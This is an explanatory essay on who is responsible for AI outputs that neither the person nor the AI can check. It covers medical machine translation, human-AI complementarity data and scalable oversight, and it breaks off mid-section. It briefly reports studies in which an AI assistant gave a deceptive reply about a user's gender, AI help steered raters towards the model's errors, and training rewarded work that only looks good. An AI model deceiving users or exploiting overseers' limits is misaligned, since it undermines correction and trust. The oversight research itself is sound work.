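# Responsibility for outputs that neither the human nor the AI can check alone

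## What does it mean that neither the person nor the AI can check the answer?

People now do much of their work with AI systems, including drafting contracts, writing software and translating documents. Here, a *pair* means one person and one AI system that together produce or approve an output. In most pairs, at least one member can tell whether the output is right, but in some neither can, and they release it anyway.

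In one example, an emergency physician in the United States who speaks only English is sending home a patient who reads only Chinese. The patient needs written instructions on which drugs to take and when to come back. A professional translation usually takes several days, or 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional circumstances, according to Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*. So the physician pastes the text into a translation program and prints the result. This is becoming common. Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, cite a survey in which 57% of US physicians already used AI translation or planned to adopt it within a year.

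In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) ran real discharge instructions through Google Translate. One English sentence told a patient with epilepsy to resume two drugs, zonisamide and carbamazepine, and to take a third, clonazepam, for one week as a "bridge" (a short course that covers a gap in treatment). When a human translator put the Chinese output back into English, it opened with a diagnosis of "seizure of seizure" and ended with a week of something named "Clonazepam-am-bridge". Bilingual physicians judged the translation inadequate and its clinical risk life-threatening. A physician who can't read Chinese couldn't tell from the output that anything was wrong.

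The physician knows which translation errors would be dangerous. A wrong drug name or a missing "one week" could put the patient back in the emergency room, while a clumsy phrase elsewhere might do no harm. But the physician cannot tell whether the translation contains either kind of error. The patient can read the page and might notice obvious nonsense, but has no English original to compare it with and no medical training to recognize a wrong instruction in a fluent sentence.

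The translation system handles both languages, but it doesn't reliably show where it has failed. A second program may not either. Mehandru and colleagues also ran a quality estimation model, which predicts how good a translation is without a human reference translation. The model gave its best label, "consistent" with the source, to two of nine translations that the bilingual physicians considered moderately to life-threateningly harmful.

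That software was older, but newer systems still have the weakness. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 inputs on which most leading systems fail, each with written rules for spotting the failure. One input is the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." All the leading systems shown translated "nurses" with the feminine Czech word, although the sentence makes clear that both are men. The best of 29 models satisfied every rule on only about 40% of the test examples, yet when other models were asked to rate its translations, their average ratings ranged from 72 to 87 out of 100. The likely reason, according to Zouhar and colleagues, is that a model judging a translation may miss an error for the same reason the translating model made it. For a physician, these high ratings are more worrying than the 40% figure, which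 doesn't show how well a model would translate an ordinary leaflet because the examples were chosen for difficulty.

A system's stated confidence helps only somewhat. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited an Apple on-device language model and found that its stated confidence averaged about 99%, whether its answers were right or wrong. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence barely more often than chance (0.53 on factual questions and 0.52 on mathematical ones, where 0.5 is chance). Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured 0.73 and 0.68 for two larger models. Confidence scores at that level are informative, but far from enough to identify the one bad sentence on a page.

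### Verifying, and three things that resemble it

To *verify* an output is to establish whether that particular output is right without relying on the word of whoever produced it. Each part of this definition excludes something people easily mistake for verification.

Producing an answer doesn't check it. The translation program produced the seizure sentence, and asking it to translate the same passage again would give either the same text or a different one. Neither result would show whether the first translation was right.

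Finding an answer plausible is not the same as checking it. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), a study of AI translations of the Greek physician Galen, warns that fluent English can hide serious errors from a reader who has no Greek. That reader can at least judge whether the English makes sense, while the emergency physician can't judge even that about the Chinese page.

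A person can also trust a source with a good average record, but one difficulty is that the records for Chinese discharge instructions are hard to reconcile. Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, found at least 90% of sentences accurate with both ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate, and a potential for clinical harm of 6% or less. Anyaegbuna and colleagues had four newer models translate 22 medical documents into eight languages, including Chinese, and automatic measures showed that the translations preserved meaning well on average. However, Martos and colleagues found errors with a likely effect on care in 52% of machine-translated Chinese sections, against 20% of professionally translated ones. They graded passages of 30 to 80 words from instructions that a hospital had actually issued, and they used a specialised translation program,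 while the other two groups tested general-purpose language models (Kong and colleagues also tested Google Translate). All of these differences could affect the error rate.

Even if the most favourable figure is right, a physician who knows that 94 translations in 100 are harmless cannot tell whether the one in hand is among the other six. The record may be a good reason to use the program, but it does not show that this particular translation is correct.

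### Four situations

Whether anyone can verify an output depends on the pair and on the output, and there are four possibilities.

| Who can check? | Everyday example |
|---|---|
| The human alone | A bilingual receptionist reads through a machine translation of the clinic's opening hours. |
| The AI alone | An office worker who cannot program asks for a script that removes duplicate addresses. The AI system runs it and compares every line of the result with the original list. |
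| Only the two together | A cook doubts a recipe translated from Japanese, because six tablespoons of salt would ruin the soup. The AI system, directed to that one line, rereads the unit: teaspoons. |
| Not even the two together | A man has his great-grandmother's letter translated from a dialect that the AI system handles badly. The English is smooth, and he has nothing to compare it with. |

When either the person or the AI can check the answer alone, the remaining difficulty is practical, since somebody has to make sure the check happens. The hard questions concern the last two rows.

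The recipe works because the cook knows what to check and the system can check it. Zouhar and colleagues have evidence that dividing the work this way can help a lot. When they showed language models the human-written rules for each example before translating, the share of translations that passed rose from 7.2% to 89.8%. Rules that the models wrote for themselves raised it only to 12.9%. So the models could mostly translate correctly, but needed to be told what to watch for. We can't assume the same gain in the hospital, because the people who wrote those rules knew both languages and had seen the faulty translations. A physician who doesn't know Chinese can say that "one week" must be preserved, but can't tell that the Chinese for "bridge" is wrong.

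Cases like the great-grandmother's letter are not rare either. Shi and colleagues gave 3,957 questions with known answers to groups of three people and, separately, to Anthropic's model Sonnet. On 22% of the questions, the group's majority answer and the model's answer were both wrong, so choosing between them could not have produced a right one. The researchers could count these cases because they had the answer key. A person and an AI at work don't have one, so they will often be unable to tell whether they are in the cook's position or the great-grandson's.

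Outside help can make the answer checkable. A bilingual colleague can do this for the seizure sentence in a few seconds. A stronger AI model can sometimes do part of the same job, as Metzger (2026) found in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* with translations from Pali, the language of an early Buddhist canon. Models stronger than the translating ones rated each translation for risk, and the tenth they rated riskiest contained 81.6% of the major errors in a sample that other models had labelled with the help of a human translation. Models from the same class as the translating ones did clearly worse. This option may help someone who uses a middling system, but it isn't open to someone who already uses the strongest one available.

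### The same problem for those who supervise AI

AI developers are increasingly in the physician's position. They train models partly by having people judge outputs, a method that depends on the judges being able to tell good work from bad. Shi and colleagues note that when judges cannot do this, training rewards work that merely looks good. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), human supervision breaks down when the system acts faster than a person can review or works outside the reviewer's expertise.

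*Scalable oversight* (some researchers prefer "amplified oversight") is the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks where they may outperform the supervisor. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the term through two definitions. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues were concerned with making good use of limited human oversight. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues shifted the emphasis to supervising systems that may exceed their supervisors at most of the relevant skills, which is the physician's problem on a larger scale.

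Some proposals have AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, who weighs the arguments without having to solve the task. Others split a task into pieces small enough for people to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers it unclear whether such schemes work for open-ended research, where even the pieces may be hard to check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a leading AI company using these schemes in production. AI systems can also monitor other AI systems, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that the monitors are open to the same risks as the systems they monitor.

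On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had gone unproven since 1859. He made the proof with Claude, the company's model. It consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. It came with no explanatory paper, and a prose version would run to 60,000 pages, according to Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody can read and follow a proof that long, and Claude's assurance that it is sound would not be an independent check.

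People still established within a day that the proof is correct, even though no one understands it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly that statement, and the proof passed several separately written checkers. People had to understand only the short formal statement, because software independent of Claude checked the long proof.

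A week earlier, Benjamin Friedman had argued in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing a result because Lean has accepted it is "basically an appeal to authority". That seems right about someone who has only read the announcement, but it is less convincing about those who ran the checkers themselves, since they didn't rely on Alpöge's word or Claude's. The physician has no mechanical checker like Lean for discharge instructions, so nothing will automatically accept a faithful Chinese sentence and reject a dangerous one.

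### Four things called responsibility

The proof also started a quarrel about responsibility. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) protested that no human being could reasonably claim to be responsible for such a document. Alpöge is clearly responsible in one sense, because he released it and anyone may ask him why he did so without a readable paper. But nobody can yet explain why the argument works, so in another sense the association has a point. "Responsibility" covers at least four different things, and the seizure sentence shows how one can be present without another. The patient might follow the garbled instruction, take the wrong drugs and have another seizure.

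Several parties *caused* the harm. The program generated the sentence, the physician handed it over, and the hospital had no translator on hand. Causing harm is the least demanding of the four senses of responsibility, since a storm or a faulty valve can do it too.

A person is *answerable* for an act if others can rightly ask them to give reasons for it, whether or not blame follows. The physician is answerable for handing over the page, and may have a good reply, that no translator was available before Monday and an interpreter had already gone through the instructions aloud. But the physician can give no reasons for why the Chinese reads as it does.

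To be *to blame* for an act, a person must be at fault as well as answerable for it. The usual test of fault is what the physician knew, or should have known, about the risk. A person who answers for an act may have done nothing wrong.

*Liability* is a legal duty to compensate for harm, and it can exist without blame. An employer often has to pay for an employee's mistake even if the employer did everything properly. A person can also be at fault without being liable. If the physician had carelessly handed over the same page but the patient had lost it on the way home, there would be no harm to compensate.

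In easy cases these four tend to fall on the same person, because someone who could have checked the output and did not is an obvious candidate for all of them except, perhaps, the last. When neither the person nor the AI could have checked it, they no longer tend to fall on the same party. Which of them can then attach to the pair, to the person in it, or to someone behind it, such as the hospital or the software company?

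## Can two incomplete checks add up to a reliable one?

Before assigning responsibility for an error, it helps to know whether the person and the AI system could have caught it together. Each may miss many errors, but if they miss different ones, the two together could catch more than either does alone. We can measure the difference by counting the errors caught.

Suppose a person and an AI answer the same questions separately, and a third party has the *ground truth*, the right answers from an outside source. Each question then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the person and the AI each got it right. Shi and colleagues counted the questions in all four cells, including the 22% that both the human groups and Sonnet got wrong.

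| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| Human wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

The *opportunity* is the share of questions on which the human is right and the AI is wrong (12.7% here), where following the human corrects an error. The *risk* is the share on which the AI is right and the human is wrong (15.5% here), where following the human introduces one.

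A *routing* rule decides, question by question, whether to use the human's answer or the AI's. A perfect router, or *oracle*, would pick the right answer whenever either of them had it. It would keep everything the AI gets right and add the opportunity:

oracle accuracy = AI accuracy + opportunity = 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%

Adding the risk of 15.5% to the human's 62.5% gives the same total. The oracle therefore beats the AI by the opportunity and the human by the risk, so its gain over the better of the two is the smaller of those margins, here 12.7 points.

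The gain from combining two members can't be calculated from their accuracy scores alone. Two members who are each right 60% of the time gain nothing from each other if they are right on the same questions. If they are both wrong on only 10% of questions, an oracle that always picks the right answer when either member has it could reach 90%.

*Complementarity* means that the pair is more accurate than the better of its two members working alone. The oracle is the upper limit on what routing could achieve, but calculating it requires the correct answers. Measuring complementarity requires them too, so people can do it only after the event, as *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out.

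The percentages in the table are for hard questions. Shi and colleagues took their 3,957 questions from eight datasets in six areas that matter for overseeing AI, and looked for datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. They recruited 416 raters online and collected 35,613 judgements. Raters judged, for example, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, or whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive. A group's answer is often better than one person's. On questions about cultural knowledge, groups of three scored 71% and individuals about 60%, so a physician working alone may contribute less than the table suggests.

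### What agreement is worth

A radiologist who sees a fracture and then finds that the software has marked one too will feel more confident. How much more confident the radiologist should be depends on how often both are wrong about the same scan.

If the raters' errors had been independent of Sonnet's, both would have been wrong on 37.5% of 34.7% of the questions, or 13%, but both were wrong on 22%. Without those extra nine points, the opportunity would have been 21.7%, and the oracle could have reached 87%. The errors probably overlap partly because some questions are hard for everyone.

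To see how this affects agreement, suppose every question had only two options. Two wrong answers would then always match, so the raters and Sonnet would agree on the 49.8% of questions where both were right and the 22.0% where both were wrong. When they agreed, they would be right 49.8 times out of 71.8, or about 69% of the time. Sonnet's answer alone is right 65% of the time, so learning that three people agree with it would raise the chance that it is right by only four percentage points. If their errors were independent, the answer they agreed on would be right about 76% of the time. Agreement is stronger evidence on the many real questions that had more than two possible answers, because people and models that are both wrong may give different wrong answers.

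Combining the two checks matters more when the pair is looking for something rare. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, imagine a disease that one person in 1,000 has. A physician and an AI system each detect 70% of the cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. In a million people, the physician flags 700 who are ill and about 10,000 who are not, so a single flag means only a 6.5% chance of disease. If the AI's errors are independent of the physician's, both will flag 490 of the ill and only about 100 of the healthy, so two flags mean an 83.1% chance.

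All of that improvement depends on the two checks being independent. In the extreme case, where the AI reads the same X-ray as the physician and is misled by the same shadows, both flag the same 10,000 healthy people and the second flag leaves the 6.5% unchanged. A physician who treats it as fresh confirmation makes the mistake Amin and colleagues call *correlation neglect*. In their model, a person who counts the shared evidence twice in this way can end up worse off with an informative AI adviser than without one. A more capable AI does not necessarily reduce the overlap. If it learns more from the same pool of sources, the share of its information that the person already has stays about the same.

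In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) also found this kind of overlap in forecasting and social science data. Human and language-model errors were positively correlated, and telling the models to look for factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. Byun and Wilder also worked out why this matters to someone who doesn't know how good the AI is. If the two sets of errors are unrelated or tend to offset each other, and the AI's predictions have at least some minimum relation to the truth, a cautious way of using them will improve the person's accuracy on average. If the errors overlap, the person can count on an improvement only when the AI is good enough, and their own estimate poor enough, to outweigh the overlap, and in that case they are moving towards letting the AI decide.

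A second AI system is usually a worse partner than a person in this respect. Shi and colleagues measured how strongly errors were correlated, with 0 meaning unrelated and 1 meaning identical. The correlation was 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini, but 0.41 between either model and the human groups. An oracle that always picked the better of two answers would have scored 74.9% with the two models, and 78.1% or 79.1% with one model and the humans, depending on the model. The humans were less accurate overall than Gemini, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

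### Choosing between two answers

A real router has to guess who is right from signs that are available beforehand. Every time it picks the human it may win some of the opportunity or lose to some of the risk:

hybrid accuracy = AI accuracy + opportunity captured − risk incurred

Shi and colleagues tried 260 configurations, each combining a dataset, a measure of the AI's confidence, a way of rescaling that measure and a pairing of humans with a model. Some rules picked whichever side was more confident, and others turned to the human when the AI's confidence fell below a threshold. Even when the researchers chose the rule that did best on the test questions for each configuration, the average result was 0.3 percentage points below the better single source. Some rules helped a little. The best rule for Sonnet and unassisted humans scored 68.0% across all the test questions, against 67.0% for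 Sonnet alone and 79.1% for the oracle, so it captured about a twelfth of the available gain.

Confidence is a poor guide where it matters most, when the AI is confident but wrong. One measure of confidence was how often five samples of the AI's answer agreed. On unsafe household tasks, all five Sonnet samples agreed on the wrong answer in 39 cases where all three humans had the right one. Because both sides were unanimous, the rule treated these cases as ties and broke them in favour of the AI, so it chose the wrong answer all 39 times. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes the same failure in other tasks, where 76 of the 85 questions that only humans got right stayed with the AI.

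Differences in how well AI systems' confidence predicts their errors can matter more than differences in their accuracy. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had AI systems audit patient records and sent the less confident verdicts to a clinician. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a target of 76% accuracy, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

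There is a mathematical reason why confidence can't be enough. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers yes-or-no questions on which each member gives a *calibrated* probability, meaning that, for example, 80% of the cases to which a member gives 80% turn out to be yes. It proves that if a fixed rule for turning these probabilities into an answer is never less accurate than the *worse* member, whatever the situation, then the rule must essentially always follow the same member. Averaging the probabilities therefore can't guarantee that accuracy, and neither can trusting whoever is more confident.

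Suppose an AI answers 1,000 cases with 95% confidence in each and gets 50 wrong. One reviewer objects to 60 of the answers, including 40 of the errors. Another also objects to 60 but picks them no better than chance, so about three are errors. Overruling the AI whenever the reviewer objects would be right two times in three with the first reviewer and almost always wrong with the second. The AI's 95% is accurate with either reviewer, but it describes all 1,000 cases, so it doesn't show how often the AI is right on the 60 that a particular reviewer doubts.

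The theorem allows some exceptions. If the members err independently, combining their votes can improve accuracy. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 shows that a majority of independent jurors is more accurate than any one of them if each is right more often than not. With three independent jurors, each right 65% of the time, the majority is right about 72% of the time. The correlations above show that a person and an AI can't simply assume their errors are independent.

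A human and an AI can also learn from past cases which of them tends to be right when they disagree. In Shi and colleagues' data on household tasks that named specific objects and actions, when the humans refused and Sonnet accepted, the humans were right 48 times and Sonnet 15 times. A rule of siding with the refusal would have helped there, but with Gemini the same rule would have been right only 20 times and wrong 14 times. The past cases have to come from the same kind of task and preferably the same model, and their correct answers must be known. When the researchers had a language model choose who should answer based on patterns from an earlier study, this did slightly worse on average than using the AI for everything, although the difference could have been chance.

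The last exception is when the pair follows one member by default and the other overrules it only when completely certain. This is safe if the certainty is justified. The cook who doubted six tablespoons of salt could overrule the translation without being able to judge most of the Japanese recipe. A physician who can't read Chinese might likewise overrule a translation that turned 5 milligrams into 500, since the numerals in the original are often readable. But this protects only against errors that are obvious to someone who doesn't read the language.

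In practice, the person usually chooses between the two answers after seeing the AI's. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) shows when this makes the pair more accurate than either member alone. If the person never departs from an answer that both gave, the pair does better if and only if the person is right more often than wrong both when they keep their own answer against the AI's and when they switch to the AI's.

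Campagner and colleagues looked at seven sets of clinical data in which doctors decided first, saw an AI's output and decided again. Switching to the AI's answer helped more often than it hurt in all seven. In four sets, when doctors stuck to their own answer, they were wrong more often than right (by 238 decisions to 202 for knee scans, for example), and the doctor and AI together did worse than the AI alone. In the other three, the two together did better than either alone.

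### Letting the AI help the person judge

If routers can't determine when to rely on the human, perhaps the AI can help the human judge better. Shi and colleagues compared unassisted raters with raters given one of two kinds of help. In the first, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale, and the rater chose. In the second, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

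Raters' overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with smaller questions, because two larger effects nearly cancelled out. When the model was right, help raised raters' accuracy by 7.3 points with candidate answers and 11.5 points with smaller questions. When the model was wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with candidate answers and from 36.2% to 21.8% with smaller questions.

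The second change matters more for oversight, because the human is there to correct the AI's errors. In terms of the four cells, the opportunity fell from 12.7% to about 7% with Sonnet's candidates and from 13.2% to about 8% with Gemini's smaller questions, so even a perfect router would have had much less room to improve the results.

For example, a user talking about eating disorders asked an AI assistant which statement matched "my demographic trend", and the assistant picked an answer that made sense only if the user was male. When asked about the user's gender, it then said it had no information about that. All three unassisted raters recognised the second reply as deceptive. The three raters with help saw this interpretation alongside an argument that the reply was truthful, and two of them chose the wrong one.

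This was common in some datasets. When Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong and another was right, raters who picked from the list found the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% of the time on questions about which of two replies a user had preferred. With the other method, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller questions on cultural knowledge, so raters mostly reviewed its answers instead of supplying their own.

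These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues recruited raters separately for each condition and have no record of assigning them at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the fall. They also scored raters against the answers that the models gave on their own, which sometimes differed from the advice on the screen. Still, both methods shifted accuracy in the same direction by similar amounts, which makes it plausible that seeing the AI's answers pulled people towards its errors. But both methods raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, where unassisted raters did badly.

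### Earlier experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two, human or AI, was better alone. That loss was small, at 0.23 standard deviations.

The average combines gains and losses. When the human was better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (+0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues discuss one experiment that used the same design for different tasks. In classifying bird pictures, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at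 knowing when to trust themselves. If so, people who rely on AI because they can't do a task are unlikely to improve on its answers.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same team's update on generative AI, found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53, from 1,955 measurements in 420 papers) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 measurements, because most of the studies never tested the AI by itself and so couldn't show whether the human added anything to it. AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the data, and the researchers made only small checks, so individual entries may contain errors.

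In the update, pairs did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task. The researchers treat this as something to test in further experiments, since those studies may have differed in other ways too. Still, the finding is consistent with how answers combine. If both members answer the whole question, their answers can only be compared, but if each supplies a part, they can produce something that neither would have produced alone. The 2024 review left out tasks that a person or an AI can do only with the other's help, which is where an exchange might matter most.

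### Answers that neither member had

Routing only chooses between two finished answers, so it can't help when both are wrong. If the human and the AI discuss the case, they can still reach a correct answer when both started out wrong. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) draws this distinction between sending each case to one of them and having both contribute to the same case.

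The seven clinical data sets contain some evidence of this. Of the 2,701 decisions that doctor and AI both got wrong at first, 316 ended up right. But 278 decisions that both had got right ended up wrong, leaving a net gain of only 38. Two of the three data sets on which the pair did better than either doctor or AI alone accounted for 297 of the 316 corrections. In the larger of those two, on growths in the bowel, the final decisions included 359 more right answers out of 10,580 than the doctors had given alone. Corrections of shared errors, minus the cases where both had been right and the final decision was wrong, accounted for 72 of the 359. The rest came from doctors switching to the AI's answer when it was right.

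Collaboration probably doesn't explain all of the rescues. On a yes-or-no question, a doctor who changes an answer that the AI has just confirmed is rejecting both their own first answer and the AI's. The doctor could do that after second thoughts or a more careful look at the image, without any help from the AI.

Conversations give a better idea of how an exchange might work. *ChatBench* (2025) examined questions that an AI alone answered correctly less than 10% of the time, but that users working with it got right. The AI itself gave the user the right answer in 49% of these conversations with GPT-4o and 43% with a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b, probably because of how the user asked. In about 10%, the AI began with a wrong or unclear answer and improved as the conversation went on. Some of these users may have known the answer anyway, in which case the question belongs to the opportunity,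 not to the cell where both are wrong.

*Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (2025) describes another example, in which a language model gave a wrong answer with low confidence, then corrected itself after a student told it a rule about prescribing for children. In another case from the paper, a student started with the right answer but abandoned it after discussing it with a model that was wrong and fully confident.

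An exchange can even lose a correct answer that one member already had. One question in the experiment by Shi and colleagues asked for a Danish film director whose birth year fitted those of two other people. Gemini's final answer, Nicolas Winding Refn, was correct, but the raters saw only the smaller questions and some suggested answers to them. Each of the three raters relied on a different suggested fact and named a different wrong director.

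A program can also combine the two answers statistically. If past records show that the truth is usually C when the human picks A and the AI picks B, the program can answer C. *L2CU* (2026) reports combined decisions that were right for this reason even though the human and the AI were both wrong. This method requires earlier cases with known answers, and its record on those cases is the only reason it gives anyone to think C is right in the current one.

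When both members of a pair are wrong, more has to be true for them to find the right answer by talking and to know that they have found it. Suppose the cook with the Japanese recipe had decided that "six" must be a misprint for "one", while the AI stood by six tablespoons of salt. A router could only have chosen between one tablespoon and six, both wrong. The pair can still find the right amount, six teaspoons, because each has part of the missing knowledge. The cook knows how much salt a soup can take, and the AI can read the unit. The cook's doubt also gives them a reason to look again and points to one line that the AI can reread. When the AI comes back with teaspoons, the cook can tell that the amount is sensible without having to take the AI's word for it.

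If any part of this is missing, the pair will reach a correct version only by luck, if at all. The great-grandson with the letter in dialect lacks the first part, because neither he nor the AI knows what the words mean, and conversation won't supply that knowledge. The physician with the seizure sentence and the translation system may know enough between them to correct it, but the physician doesn't doubt one particular line, as the cook did, and has no way to recognise a better version.

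## How can someone judge a translation into a language they cannot read?

Even if the emergency physician doesn't know the language, several aids can suggest which lines of a translation may be wrong.

Zouhar and Bojar (2019), in *Outbound Translation User Interface Ptakopět*, call the physician's task *outbound translation*. Someone who uses a translation program to get the gist of a foreign website knows that a machine produced the text and can allow for errors. In outbound translation, the author is responsible for getting the message right but can't read the result.

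Some aids give the author a score, highlighted errors or a written assessment of the translation. Others leave the author to judge the translation by comparing two pieces of English text.

### Verdicts from another model

A quality estimation model takes the original and the translation and produces a score. Developers train it to predict the ratings people gave to earlier translations, or how much editing those translations needed.

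A translation quality score means little to a physician until someone turns it into advice. Mehandru and colleagues used a model that scores translations from −1 to 1, and chose two cutoffs based on a bilingual physician's judgments of 125 sentences from simulated medical conversations. Above 0.101, physicians saw a label describing the translation as consistent with the source. Below 0.072, they saw a warning that significant parts of the meaning were missing, and between the two, a message that most of the meaning was there. Ten of the 28 sentences in the experiment fell into this middle band, which covers less than 2% of the scale, so a tiny change in their scores could have changed the advice.

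A more serious problem is that the model has learned to predict general quality rather than danger to a patient. It may score a clumsy sentence with the right dose below a smooth one with the wrong dose. Of the nine harmful translations, the model labelled two consistent and put five in the middle band, so only two carried the warning.

Error highlights are more specific because they mark the individual words a model classifies as wrong, often in different colours for minor and critical errors. But someone who knows no Spanish can see only that something may be wrong with a red Spanish word, not what. Zouhar and Bojar's software therefore matches each foreign word to the English word it came from and colours the English word too.

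Highlighting possible errors in a translation helps only if the highlights are right. The detector in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021) classified 77% of words correctly in translations from the paper's best Czech system. This was easy to achieve because most of the words were fine. The detector scored only 0.14 on a measure that combines missed errors with false alarms, where 1 is perfect.

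A language model can also write a short assessment in English, noting, for example, that "nasogastric tube" has become "test tube", an error that Martos and colleagues found in a translation of real instructions. A physician needs to know this, if it is true. But an assessment that wrongly reports no problems can be just as fluent, and the physician cannot tell the difference. They would be trusting the model that wrote the assessment instead of the one that wrote the translation, and both may well miss the same errors.

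### Translating the translation back

*Backtranslation* means translating the Chinese back into English, usually with the same program, and comparing the result with the original. The physician can then see whether the drug names, doses and dates match, and use their medical knowledge to decide which differences matter.

The English on the screen has gone through two translations, and either could have changed the meaning. One sentence in the experiment by Mehandru and colleagues told a patient that they "had a loss of consciousness after getting an IV placed". It came back as "you lose consciousness after the vein injection", which sounds like a warning about the future. In the Chinese, a marker after the verb shows that the action is complete, so a Chinese reader would understand that the patient had already fainted. The present tense came from the translation back into English. A physician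 who rejected the sentence because of its tense would have been responding to an error that wasn't in the Chinese.

The second translation can also hide an error. In medical English, to "hold" a medicine means to stop taking it for now. Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, found that the program had translated an instruction to hold a kidney medicine as "keep taking" it in Chinese and "keep" it in Spanish. Human translators put these sentences back into English, which revealed the errors. But if a program had translated the Spanish back and chosen "hold" for the verb, the physician would have seen the original sentence word for word, while the patient went on taking a drug that could kill them.

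Using a different program to translate the text back may reduce this risk, since a second program is less likely to repeat the first one's choices. Some risk remains because both programs can use the same ambiguous word.

Backtranslation sometimes exposes a mistake in the original. In the same set of instructions, a clinician had typed "low back stain" instead of "strain", and the Chinese translation mentioned a spot on the patient's back. Seeing "spot" in the backtranslation could have led the clinician to notice the typo. A high score for translation quality would not have revealed it, because the translation was faithful to what the clinician wrote.

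### Answering the same questions twice

A physician comparing a long English sentence with its backtranslation may overlook a changed dose among harmless changes of wording. *ASKQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) presents a more selective way to compare them. A language model first breaks the original sentence into separate facts, and another program discards any that the sentence doesn't support. A language model then uses the remaining facts to write questions about the sentence, usually around three. It answers each question twice, once from the original and once from the backtranslation. If the answers differ, the translation may be wrong.

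For the kidney medicine, one question might be what the patient should do with it before seeing the kidney doctor. The answer from the original is "hold it", and from a correct backtranslation of the faulty Chinese it is "keep taking it". The physician can see the problem at once in a table with the two answers side by side.

The method can fail if the backtranslation is wrong. Ki and colleagues argue that a good program is unlikely to hide an error when translating back, and that at worst it will introduce new errors and make the user too cautious. This is probably true of most errors, but if the backtranslation restores "hold", both answers in the table will be "hold it" and the physician will be wrongly reassured. The researchers also tried answering the questions directly from the foreign text, which avoids backtranslation, but that version was worse at separating critical errors from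 minor ones.

The questions can also fail to reveal an error. The method had trouble with changes of degree, such as "small" becoming "very small", which could matter in a sentence about how much bleeding is normal after an operation.

Ki and colleagues tested the method on medical translations in which professional translators had marked the errors. An automatic rule that accepted or rejected each translation based on how well its answers matched agreed with the translators' markings 75.8% of the time. Rules based on other automatic measures agreed between 60% and 69% of the time. But a much cruder rule, which rejected a translation only if more than five answers differed, agreed 74.2% of the time. The translations had an average of 3.4 questions each, so this rule must have accepted nearly all of them. Most of the 75.8% agreement is therefore probably due to most of the translations being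 acceptable.

### What physicians did with two of these aids

Mehandru and colleagues tested how physicians use such aids. They recruited 65 physicians who knew no Chinese and showed them 28 sentences from six sets of discharge instructions, each with Google's Chinese translation. For each sentence, the physicians decided whether to give the translation to a patient and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then judged the same sentences again, this time with 30 physicians seeing the quality estimation model's label and 35 seeing Google's backtranslation.

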